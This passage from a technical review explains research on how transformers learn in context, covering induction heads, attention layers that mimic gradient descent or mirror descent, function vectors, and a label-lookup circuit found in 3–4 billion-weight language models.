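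This is a correlation, and something else could cause both changes. Perhaps the model first becomes able to combine heads from different layers at this point, which would make other mechanisms possible too. To test this, the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the key before it, which does the first head's job. One-layer models then showed the jump as well, and deeper models showed it earlier. The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models. In small models without feedforward blocks, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with those blocks, induction heads clearly contributed, but it was less certain that they accounted for most of it. The researchers did not run this experiment on their largest models, which had up to about 13 billion weights.

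Researchers found attention heads in a 40-layer model that copy from earlier text that is similar but not identical. One test used lines such as "July bird: 0" and "gray pineapple: 3", where the number depends on whether the line names a month or a colour, and an animal or a fruit. At the colon, one head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. The same head also copies random sequences, so a single mechanism might account for both exact repetition and analogy. But these few selected examples show only that this is plausible, not how common it is.

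*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the removal test to three language models, using made-up token sequences as the task. When the output of every induction head was set to zero, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. The model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it must have contributed. Removing enough of any network will damage it, but in a control test, removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

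### When the answer is not in the prompt

Copying cannot explain how a model gives the capital of a country after seeing the capitals of other countries. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, designed a small version of this problem with 64 kinds of item, 32 labels and three tasks, each of which assigns labels to items in its own random way. A prompt shows four items with their labels, all from one task, and then a fifth item that is not among the four. To label it, the network has to identify the task and give the label it learned for that item in that task.

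The researchers trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and a small classifier on top. Its accuracy rose in three jumps, and the attention pattern changed at each one:

| Accuracy | First layer attends to | Second layer attends to | Information used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | the item to be labelled | the item to be labelled | nothing from the examples |
| about 75% | the labels in the examples | the item to be labelled | labels, but not which item each belongs to |
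| 100% | each label's own item, joining the two | the joined pairs | the complete examples |

At first the network knows the three labels an item can have and in effect picks one. The second stage is less obvious, since it is not clear how labels could help without their items. Minegishi and colleagues explain it with a simpler case of two tasks, in which every item has a different label. Suppose the item is a dog, with label 5 in one task and label 2 in the other. If a 5 appears among the examples, it belongs to some other item, so it cannot be the dog's label in this task, and the answer must be 2. With $K$ items and four examples, the wrong label appears with probability $4/(K-1)$, and otherwise the network has to guess between two. The expected accuracy is therefore

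$$\frac{4}{K-1}+\frac12\left(1-\frac{4}{K-1}\right)=\frac12+\frac{2}{K-1},$$

or about 79% for eight items and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to this circuit matched the formula almost perfectly. The circuit also does not care which example a label is attached to, and accuracy on prompts with shuffled labels rose as it formed. Sewon Min and colleagues had found in 2022 that language models often do nearly as well with random labels in their examples, and a circuit of this type would be one explanation.

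To test whether the attention patterns cause the accuracy, the researchers trained networks from the start with only the connections of one stage. Each network levelled off at the accuracy of its stage, and the one with the final pattern went straight to 100%. This shows that each pattern is sufficient for its level of accuracy, but not what would happen to a fully trained network that lost the pattern, which Olsson's removals tested.

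With two heads per layer, the three jumps disappeared from the accuracy curve. One head kept the early pattern while the other moved to the label-only pattern and then to the final one. A learning curve can therefore be smooth even when the model's procedure changes abruptly.

### Fitting a function to examples

In these experiments the network only has to choose among tasks it has met before. Numerical problems allow an endless supply of new tasks, and statisticians already have many algorithms to compare the network with. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) used linear regression. Each input was a list of 20 random numbers, and its answer was a weighted sum of them. Each prompt had its own coefficients for that sum, which applied to all of its examples. A 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million weights trained on 32 million such prompts.

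The natural comparison is least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors on the examples. If several choices fit equally well, it takes the one with the smallest coefficients. With noise-free data, it needs 20 examples to find all 20 coefficients exactly. On a scale where always answering zero scores 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It could not have reached this accuracy by remembering coefficients from training, since even the closest of the 32 million lists would have given an error of about 0.2. It also wasn't averaging the answers of similar examples, since its error after 40 examples was still only 0.004 when the signs of the inputs were arranged so that the new input almost always lay far from all the examples.

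This match in behaviour has limits. When Garg and colleagues made all the inputs three times as large as in training, the transformer's error after 40 examples rose to 0.58. With inputs a third of the usual size, it was 0.30. Least squares makes no error in either case. Whatever the network computes is close to least squares on inputs like those it trained on, but differs from it on others.

Transformers trained the same way also learned harder functions from examples in the prompt. On small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, the transformer's error after 100 examples was 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used program for learning trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which are all that matter for these trees. Garg and colleagues did not identify the transformer's procedure, but they suggested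 that studying it might reveal a new algorithm that needs fewer examples.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

For linear regression, there is a simple reason why attention might be able to learn. Take a model with one coefficient, $\hat y=wx$, and examples $(x_i,y_i)$. The loss and its gradient are

$$L(w)=\tfrac12\sum_i(wx_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \frac{dL}{dw}=\sum_i(wx_i-y_i)\,x_i.$$

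Starting from $w=0$, the gradient is $-\sum_i y_ix_i$, so one step of size $\eta$ leads to $w=\eta\sum_i y_ix_i$. The prediction for a new input $x_q$ is then

$$\hat y_q=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\,x_q).$$

This has the same form as the output of an attention head without the softmax, which is called linear attention. If each example has key $x_i$ and value $\eta y_i$, and the query is $x_q$, the head multiplies each key by the query and adds up the values weighted by these products, which gives exactly $\hat y_q$. With several inputs, $x_i$ and $x_q$ become lists of numbers, and the product $x_ix_q$ becomes the sum of the products of matching entries. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives this construction for the general case.

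Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and the step size is 0.1. One step of gradient descent moves the coefficient from 0 to $0.1(2\cdot1+4\cdot2)=1.0$, and the prediction is 3.0. The attention head computes

$$0.1\,(2\cdot1\cdot3+4\cdot2\cdot3)=0.1\,(6+24)=3.0.$$

Both examples fit $y=2x$, so the exact answer is 6, and one step gets halfway there. A second step requires a second layer. In the construction, the first layer also updates the examples by subtracting the new coefficient's prediction from each answer, so the answers 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The second layer applies the same formula to these remaining errors and gets $0.1(1\cdot1\cdot3+2\cdot2\cdot3)=1.5$, which raises the prediction from 3.0 to 4.5. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same prediction, because its second step moves the coefficient from 1.0 to 1.5. A third layer would reach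 5.25, and each further layer would halve the remaining gap.

This network never stores the coefficient. It computes only predictions and remaining errors, so someone searching the activations for 1.5 would not find it, even though the network is learning a linear model. The step size is part of the weights and is the same for every prompt. In this example, a step size of 0.2 would have given the exact answer in one step. But it would overshoot on larger inputs, as the learned step size did earlier on steeper losses. With the examples (2, 4) and (4, 8), which fit the same line, the prediction would be 24.

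### What trained layers compute

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten examples each, where every input was a list of ten numbers and shared a token with its answer. They tested it on 10,000 new problems against the constructed layer, which used the best step size they could find. The two layers made almost the same predictions, and their predictions changed in almost the same way as the new input changed.

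Because the underlying algorithms could still differ, the researchers compared the weights directly. After a simple rescaling that doesn't affect what the layer computes, the trained weights matched the constructed ones. A layer with the average of the two sets of weights performed as well as either. On larger inputs, the trained layer failed in the same way as gradient descent with a fixed step size. This is much stronger evidence than a match in behaviour. The inner learner meets the standard of legibility because the construction specifies the whole algorithm, matches the trained weights and correctly predicts where the network will fail.

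Deeper networks were harder to explain. Transformers with two or five linear attention layers did better than two or five steps of gradient descent. The researchers could account for this by adding one operation to each step, which changes the inputs as follows:

$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j.$$

Here $X$ holds all the example inputs, $I$ leaves its input unchanged, and $\gamma$ is a small number that training can set. Gradient descent is slow when the loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others, because a step small enough for the steep directions makes little progress in the shallow ones. This operation shrinks the inputs most in the steep directions. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. With $\gamma=0.05$, the operation multiplies the inputs by 0.5 in the first direction and 0.95 in the second. Curvature depends on the square of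 the inputs, so it falls to 2.5 and about 0.9, and gradient descent can safely take a much larger step.

The researchers call this variant GD++, and it is a partial move towards second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Newton's method, the best-known of these, uses the full curvature and solves any least-squares problem with a unique answer in one step. GD++ with a separate step size and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all, gave almost the same predictions as the five-layer transformer. But the simple rescaling no longer made the two sets of weights interchangeable, and averaging them increased the loss. So at five layers, the evidence was already limited to a match in behaviour. The two also agreed less closely when the researchers put back the softmax and other standard components.

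### The same answers from different algorithms

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues made the most careful behavioural comparison. They too began with constructions, one for gradient descent and another for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. They then trained transformers on prompts with 40 examples and compared their predictions with those of several known methods. The most informative prompts had fewer examples than unknown coefficients. Many sets of coefficients then fit the examples perfectly, so algorithms that give the same outputs on the examples can still make different predictions for a new input.

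On noise-free problems with eight coefficients, a 16-layer transformer closely matched least squares, including the use of small coefficients when several solutions fit the examples. With noisy data, it behaved like ridge regression with the penalty a Bayes-optimal predictor would use. The closest match also depended on the number of layers. A one-layer model was closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. So transformers may not use a single algorithm for regression.

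None of this settles which steps the network takes. Akyürek and colleagues separate the question of which answers a system computes from the question of how it arrives at them, and comparing outputs addresses only the former. The worked example shows how large the gap can be. The exact prediction is

$$\frac{\sum_i x_iy_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}\,x_q=\frac{10}{5}\cdot3=6.$$

Gradient descent approaches the least-squares prediction of 6 by correcting errors, and gives 3.0 after one layer and 4.5 after two. Another network could first estimate $x_q/\sum_i x_i^2$, which is 0.6, and not use the answers in the prompt until its last layer. It could start with a rough guess of $0.1\cdot3=0.3$, use the example inputs to improve this to 0.45 in its first layer, and multiply by $\sum_i x_iy_i=10$ in its second, which also gives 4.5. With one more layer, the estimate would be 0.525 and the prediction 5.25, the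 same as after three steps of gradient descent. The two procedures agree on every prompt at every depth, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

The two networks are easy to tell apart by their internal values. If the answers in the prompt change from 2 and 4 to 3 and 6, the value at the new input's position after the first layer changes in the error-correcting network but stays at 0.45 in the other.

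Akyürek and colleagues used probes to look for two intermediate quantities on problems with four coefficients. These were the sum of each input times its answer, which is 10 in the worked example, and the least-squares coefficients. The probes could recover the sums from about layer 7 and the coefficients from about layer 12, the order in which an algorithm would need them. Probes were much worse at recovering the sums from a second transformer, which had nothing to learn from the prompt because the coefficients in its training problems never changed. In the first transformer, probes that could detect only linear encodings did worse than more flexible ones, so the network stores these quantities in a less direct form than the constructions do. The researchers called this evidence preliminary. A flexible probe can do some of the computation itself, and the researchers did not alter the quantities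 to see whether the predictions changed.

### A learner inside a sequence predictor

These regression models were all trained on prompts made of examples and answers, so their training task was to learn from examples. Language models are trained only to predict the next token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) asked whether a similar learner appears under that kind of training. They used sequences from simple systems that resemble physical ones. In the basic version, each observation $s_t$ is a list of numbers, and a hidden matrix turns it into the next observation, with some noise. Every sequence has a new random matrix, so the network can predict well only by working out the matrix from the sequence so far.

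The researchers proposed that the network treats each pair of neighbouring observations as a training example and looks for a matrix $\Phi$ that makes

$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\tfrac12\,\|s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\|^2$$

small. This would be mesa-optimization, though with a modest objective, since all it asks for is a good fit to the sequence so far.

The network first has to form the pairs, because each token holds only one observation. Probes showed that after training, the first layer's output at each position also contained the previous observation. When each observation revealed only part of the system's state, the first layer combined about four observations, as the theory predicts. The first head in Olsson's copying circuit performs the same joining step. The later layers differ from that circuit, in which an induction head relies on the softmax to single out the best match. When von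 Oswald and colleagues replaced a later softmax layer with a linear layer trained to imitate it, the network worked almost as well, provided that the observations had enough dimensions. Replacing the first layer made the network perform much worse. This evidence comes from intervening on the network, and it counts against the idea that these networks only look up similar cases.

Linear attention again gave the clearest results for the fitting step. When each token already contained a pair of observations, a single layer learned to perform one step of gradient descent almost exactly, and it also learned a useful starting value for $\Phi$. Because training set both the starting value and the step size, the researchers describe the result as a version of MAML that runs inside the network.

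In a six-layer transformer, researchers could replace the 3,200 weights of each head with a formula that has 16 adjustable numbers and lose almost no accuracy. Yet they found the formula too convoluted to connect with their theory. A short formula does not by itself make a procedure easy to follow, because people still have to understand why the formula works.

They used probes instead. The next observation became easier to read off with each layer, as expected if the network improves its prediction step by step. So did the current observation after a correction for curvature, $(SS^{\top}+\tfrac1\lambda I)^{-1}s_t$, where $S$ holds the earlier observations and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large values in $\Phi$. This correction is the many-dimensional form of $x_q/\sum_i x_i^2$ in the worked example. The trained networks therefore seem to combine both procedures from that example,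 reducing the error while also correcting for curvature, which makes them faster than plain gradient descent.

Standard transformers with three and seven layers improved over a sequence almost exactly as the proposed algorithm did with three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the transformers, which makes the agreement more convincing. They also built a layer that solves the least-squares problem directly, and a two-layer network containing it did better than the deeper standard ones. For full transformers, though, the evidence is still limited to probes, similar performance and the replacement of single layers. Nobody has matched a full transformer's weights to an algorithm, as the 2022 experiments did for one layer.

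The account does explain why the sequence-trained networks did poorly on ordinary regression prompts, in which inputs and answers alternate. Their error rose at first, then fell with more examples, but stayed higher than that of least squares. The first layer joins every pair of neighbours, so it joins each input to its answer but also joins each answer to the next, unrelated input. The later layers then use both kinds of pair in the fit. Least squares with the same faulty pairs produces a similar error curve. The researchers largely corrected the problem by placing a specially trained separator token between examples.

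### Choosing among past tokens

Fitting a matrix to lists of numbers is a poor model of text, which consists of separate symbols. In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) studied a task closer to language. Each new token depends on one of the last $m$ tokens, chosen at random. A table gives the probability of each token after any other, and the network can store this table in its weights because it is the same in all sequences. How often each of the $m$ positions is chosen varies between sequences, so the network has to learn these frequencies, $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$, from the context.

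Ordinary gradient descent is awkward here, because adding or subtracting can make a frequency negative or leave the total different from one. Mirror descent avoids this by multiplying each frequency by a positive factor and then rescaling them all to add up to one. If $g_i$ is the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to $\lambda_i$, so that a positive $g_i$ means the data favour a larger $\lambda_i$, the update is

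$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\frac{\lambda_i\,e^{\eta g_i}}{\sum_j\lambda_j\,e^{\eta g_j}}.$$

Starting from equal frequencies, this is a softmax of $\eta g_i$. The construction for regression had to remove the softmax, but here the softmax computes the result.

D'Angelo and Flammarion built a three-layer, attention-only transformer that performs one step of mirror descent. For every token so far, the first layer computes how likely each earlier position is to have produced it. The second layer averages these probabilities over the sequence, and the third applies a softmax to the averages. If the averages for two positions are 0.7 and 0.3 and the network multiplies them by 5 before the softmax, the estimated frequencies are about 0.88 and 0.12. D'Angelo and Flammarion proved that when there is little evidence, a single step with the right step size matches the Bayes-optimal predictor to a first approximation.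 On longer sequences, a few more steps bring the estimate closer to the Bayes-optimal one. But running mirror descent until it converges makes the predictions worse, because it then finds the frequencies that fit the sequence best and ignores the uncertainty about them.

Transformers trained from random weights ended up close to the construction in their predictions, attention patterns and stored table, and deeper ones performed about as well as several steps of mirror descent. As with regression, the evidence is most detailed for shallow networks, where researchers can compare the network's parts, as well as its predictions, with those of the construction. But this inner learner is easier to read than the one for regression, in which the coefficient never appears as a number. In the three-layer construction, the last layer's attention weights are the estimated frequencies, so anyone who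 knows this can look at them to see what the network has learned about the sequence.

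## How much of this holds in large language models?

The networks whose learning procedures people can write down are small, and most were trained on the same kind of problem they were later tested on. Large language models train on ordinary text, which rarely contains neat lists of examples and answers. Some researchers have looked in these models for gradient descent, the algorithm they already knew from small networks. Others have learned more by starting from a model's behaviour and searching for the parts of the model that the behaviour depends on.

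### Does a language model run gradient descent on its prompt?

Damai Dai and colleagues argued in 2023 that when large language models learn from a prompt, this amounts to a hidden form of fine-tuning. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi reply in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) that the evidence supports a much weaker claim, because the constructions show that a transformer can run gradient descent, not that training on text makes it do so.

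Researchers have questioned several assumptions behind applying results from regression networks to large language models. Unlike language models, the regression networks were trained specifically to learn from examples. The weights constructed to carry out gradient descent also include the step size divided by the number of examples, so weights that suit ten examples are wrong for twenty. In a model the size of LLaMA, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, the construction would set more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero.

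The objection about training is serious, though von Oswald and colleagues partly answered it with their later networks, which were trained only to predict the next observation. The objection about empty matrices is weak because it depends on the coordinates used for the activations. Rotating the coordinates fills the matrices with non-zero numbers without changing the computation.

A better argument is that the order of the examples affects a language model's answers but makes no difference to gradient descent on a batch, which adds up the errors from all of them. Shen and colleagues put eight labelled news items into LLaMA's prompt in ten different orders, and for comparison trained the model on the same items. The output probabilities varied more with the order in the prompt than with the order in training, even for versions of gradient descent in which order has some effect. This rules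 out an exact match with gradient descent, but the results would still fit a learner that roughly follows it and gives more weight to recent examples.

The researchers also compared prompting and fine-tuning on four text classification tasks, using one to eight examples, and prompting was usually more accurate. On the news items, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. The model's ten most likely tokens also differed more between prompting and fine-tuning than between two orderings of the same prompt. This comparison is limited, though, because most pairs of fine-tuned models, trained at different rates or for different lengths of time, also disagreed with each other by the same measure.

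So prompting a language model is not like fine-tuning it on the same examples. It may still resemble gradient descent on a small model hidden inside the large one. Shen and colleagues trained only the value matrix of a single layer, where the constructions suggest such a model might be, and again found a gap between training and prompting. But they could not search every subset of the weights, and they describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

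### A prompt as a temporary change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, connect prompts with weight changes in a different way, which needs no assumption about what the model has learned. In a transformer block, attention is the only part that lets the examples affect the last token. Let $a$ be the attention output at that token when the examples are missing, and $a_C$ the output when they are present. The feedforward block then multiplies this output by its first weight matrix, $W$. Removing the examples and adding the following matrix to $W$ has exactly the same effect as keeping them:

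$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^{\top}}{\|a\|^2}.$$

To check this, multiply $\Delta W$ by $a$. The result is $W(a_C-a)$, so $(W+\Delta W)a=Wa_C$. With small numbers, take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad a_C=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both $Wa_C$ and $(W+\Delta W)a$ are then $(3,4)$. The update has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row, here $(1,0)$. Of all the changes to $W$ that would work, it is the smallest. (Real transformers also add each block's input to its output, and the full version of the formula then needs a second term, a vector.)

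The formula is exact, but it doesn't explain why a trained model learns from examples, because it holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network that learns nothing from them. The model never computes the update, which is why Dherin and colleagues call it implicit. The update also depends on the token. If another token has the attention output $(0,1)$ without the examples, the patched matrix gives $(1,2)$, the same as the original matrix, so the patch has no effect there. If the examples matter for that token too, it needs its own patch.

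Dherin and colleagues also show that adding the prompt's tokens one at a time produces a series of updates with the form of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this form is a matter of algebra. Any series of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient steps if one can choose a new loss at each step. The form would matter if the loss measured success at the task, but they recover such a loss, least squares, only for linear attention with specially chosen weights.

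For ordinary attention, they report experiments on linear regression. The updates implied by the prompt reduced the error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and pointed in similar directions. In a one-layer transformer, a single fixed patch fitted to up to 100 queries nearly reproduced the examples' effect on new queries. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), a follow-up, also used linear regression in its tests. These experiments come closest to answering Shen and colleagues, but they do not involve a language model, where the gap was found.

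### Vectors that stand for a task

Researchers who began with real language models found a representation of a task that they could extract from some prompts and insert into others. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models lists of word pairs, such as words with their opposites or countries with their capitals. They averaged each attention head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then scrambled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. On this scrambled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became. They added together the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects and called the sum a function vector for the task.

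They added this vector to the activations about a third of the way through the network, while the model processed a single word with no examples. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions the model could answer when it had ten examples.

| Model | Weights | Heads used | No examples | No examples, with vector | Scrambled examples | Scrambled, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
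| GPT-J | 6 billion | 10 of 448 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 50 of 2,816 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 100 of 5,120 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued phrases of the form "The word x means", it produced the opposite of x 1.5% of the time without the vector for opposites and 55% of the time with it. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reported the same kind of vector at about the same time.

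People can use a function vector to identify which task a model has inferred from its examples, but not how the model inferred it. The vector also does not contain the answers. Todd and colleagues found that adding it in the late layers had little effect, which suggests that it triggers a computation that those layers carry out. The model had already learned the opposites and the capitals, so the vector may only select a skill that training on text had stored in the weights. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, but describes how such vectors arise and work as poorly understood.

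*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion weights, represents individual answers. The model had to name things from descriptions, such as "moon" from "Earth's natural satellite". Its accuracy was 75% after one example and 88% after 24. From roughly the middle layers on, the activations for different things kept nearly the same arrangement relative to each other, and this arrangement became more similar across different sets of examples as the sets grew. Xu and colleagues transplanted and removed this part of the activations, and concluded that the model's answers depend on it. This identifies a quantity that the model uses, but again not the rule that turns examples into that quantity.

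### Induction heads or function-vector heads?

Olsson and colleagues traced in-context learning in small models to induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Function vectors come from a different set of heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two types in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They ranked every head by how strongly it behaved as each type and took the top 2% of each ranking. The two lists had no heads in common in seven of the models, but most heads on one list scored higher on the other measure than about 90% of all heads.

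Because of this correlation, removing induction heads can also remove heads that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed the strongest induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than 1 billion weights, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing randomly chosen heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially more, and this gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

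This is compatible with the results of Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, on that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models. Predicting late tokens in a long text and inferring a task from ten examples are both called in-context learning, but they depend on different parts of the network. The kind of task also matters, since removing induction heads severely hurt performance on made-up token sequences, where a model can hardly rely on a skill it already has.

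In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. The researchers suspect that the simpler induction mechanism helps the network learn the more complex one.

### A lookup table inside the prompt

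*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) gives the most complete account so far of in-context learning in a language model. It covers three models with 3 to 4 billion weights: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The prompts contained up to twelve short sentences, each followed by one of two labels. The labels could be meaningless words, such as "foo" after every happy sentence and "bar" after every unhappy one, so the model had to learn from the prompt which label went with which kind of sentence. It does this in three steps.

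1. In the middle layers, about twenty heads copy the class of each sentence (happy or unhappy) to the position of the label that follows it. That position now holds both the label and the class it goes with.
2. At the end of the prompt, the model works out the class of the new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, two heads do much of this.
3. In the upper layers, about ninety heads attend to the label positions whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy the labels they find there.

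Gao and Gao tested the steps by moving activations between pairs of prompts that differed in only one place. When they replaced a sentence with one from the other class, the model's answer shifted, and this effect passed through the keys at the label positions. When they swapped the labels, the effect passed through the values. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length made almost no difference, so almost nothing about the sentence except its class affected the answer.

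In Qwen3-4B, removing 20 of the heads that read the labels lowered the log-probability of the right label, relative to the wrong one, by 0.74 nats, which roughly halves the odds of a correct answer. Removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02 nats. Another 24 heads work against whichever label came last. Removing them raised the relative log-probability of the right label by 1.39 nats on average, but biased the model towards the most recent label. No single head was essential, since removing any one lowered the relative log-probability by at most 0.14 nats.

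The account also covers when the model will fail to use its examples. A direction in the activations tracks whether any label has occurred twice. If none has, the reading heads attend to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. The models found the right label only about 20% of the time with one example per class, compared with 96% with six. Gao and Gao could switch the reading on by adding this direction to the activations. They then trained small transformers from scratch to see how such a switch develops. It appeared only when copying an unrepeated label was likely to give the wrong answer in the training data, so the task distribution shaped the procedure here too.

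To test whether their list of heads was complete, they kept the 189 listed heads, out of 1,152 in Qwen3-4B, active at the last position and replaced the outputs of the other heads there with averages. The model preferred the right label at least as strongly as before, whereas keeping a random set of 189 heads instead removed nearly all of that preference. Keeping an earlier list of 79 heads had preserved about 60% of it. All other positions ran normally, so the test confirms how the model reads the stored labels but not how it stores them.

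Some predictions failed. A formula for how a head divides its attention, fitted on prompts with twelve examples, worked for prompts with one example per class but not for prompts with eighteen examples. Gao and Gao also could not identify the parts that produce roughly half of the model's signal that a label has repeated.

They say that their circuit contains no step resembling a gradient update. This differs less from the small-model results than it seems to, because a single step of gradient descent from zero is also a kind of lookup, which weights each answer by how well its input matches the new one. Only later steps correct earlier errors, and the language models appear not to make these corrections, at least on this task.

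The circuit also helps explain why order matters so much. The reading heads favour recent labels, and the heads that push against the last label cancel this bias only on average. Reordering the examples left the average result the same, but on half the prompts it shifted the balance between the labels by more than one nat.

When the labels were real words, such as "animal" and "food", the models relied on the words' meanings as well as the examples. Gao and Gao separated the two influences by swapping the words in half of the prompts, and found them about equally strong in the three models. Across four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, the influence of meaning fell from about the same as that of the examples to about three quarters of it, so the larger models relied somewhat more on the examples. Brown and colleagues could not say whether GPT-3 learned a task from the prompt or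 recognised one it knew, but these models do both at once.

### Procedures that match no textbook method

Gao and Gao's models perform a task that a person could also solve with a lookup table. For more varied tasks, training may produce a procedure that has no name. Wu, Wang and Yao (*Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, 2025) tested this with three kinds of artificial classification problem, each designed so that a different known method was best. The first method compares a new item with every example, the second compares it with the average of each class, and the third compresses all the examples into a single summary.

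A transformer trained on only one kind of problem drew the same boundaries between classes as the best method for that kind. When trained on a mixture of all three kinds, it did nearly as well on each as the specialist method, which none of the three methods managed after training on the same mixture. It could also solve problems of a fourth kind, where the label depends on how far a point lies from the centre. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformer doesn't simply recognise the kind of problem and pick the right method. It was also sensitive to changes in the distribution of the data, as one would expect if its procedure is fitted to the training data and is not a general method.

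Wu and colleagues say that the nature of the learned algorithm is unknown. They compared the transformer's answers with those of other methods but did not examine its internal workings, so people may still be able to follow the algorithm if it is identified. Their transformers were also trained on artificial problems, not on text. Still, the result shows a risk in studying large models this way. Anyone who compares a large model only with known algorithms will find the closest match, even if the model runs a different algorithm.

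### Several tasks in one prompt

Earlier tasks in a prompt can change how a model learns later ones. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) gave a version of GPT-3 five small linear regression problems in a row, with five points each. All the lines sloped downwards and lay far below zero. At first the model predicted rising lines with positive values, but after two problems it predicted falling ones. Its predictions improved from one problem to the next as well as within each problem.

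The same happened with two-armed bandits, which the prompt described as slot machines in different casinos. Before the first casino, the model estimated an average reward of about 545 points, when the true average was zero. After five casinos, its estimates were close to the true average, and it also made better choices. Smaller GPT-3 models did not show the effect in the regression test. Among open models, mpt-30b did, but Llama 2 and Falcon-40b did not.

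Coda-Forno and colleagues describe this as in-context learning that improves through in-context learning. A fixed Bayesian procedure that tracks both the current task and the kind of task it usually gets would behave the same way, so the model need not be rewriting its own learning rule. But this effect makes the model harder to predict, because the same five examples can lead to different answers depending on what came earlier in the prompt.

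Earlier examples in the context can also make predictions worse. In *When Context Sticks*, small transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions received examples of one type followed by examples of the other. The more linear examples came first, the worse the transformers predicted the quadratic function that followed. Additional quadratic examples helped, but each helped less than the last. Transformers trained first on linear and then on quadratic functions recovered fastest, and those trained on both in random order were the least robust.

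None of these networks was trained on sequences in which the function changed, so the theory of Ortega and colleagues predicts some of this difficulty. Suppose a network has learned from episodes with one coin each to estimate the chance of heads as $(h+1)/(n+2)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. If 20 tosses of a coin that always lands heads are followed by 20 tosses of one that always lands tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at 21/42, or one half. A learner that started over when the coin changed would put it below 5%.

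There is some evidence that language models also have trouble with changes of subject, although their training text contains many and they might therefore cope better than the small networks. *When Context Sticks* reports an experiment by Coleman and colleagues in which Vicuna-13B, a chat model, answered every question about a short story correctly when the prompt contained only that story. With eight stories in the prompt, accuracy fell to about 75%. Deleting the older stories helped, but summarising them did not prevent the decline. The model may have failed to find the right story rather than failed to abandon an old rule, so the experiment doesn't show that the same mechanism is at work as in the small networks.

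### How much can people state as a procedure?

There is still no general theory of in-context learning. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey from January, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) count it among the phenomena that are hard to bring under one framework, and write that researchers have to treat language models largely as black boxes. In August, Hill et al. (2026) wrote in *The Illusion of Replacement* that the theory is unsettled even for the simple functions that in-context learning is known to succeed on. They list accounts based on gradient descent, Bayesian inference and choosing among algorithms, and one in which the model runs no algorithm.

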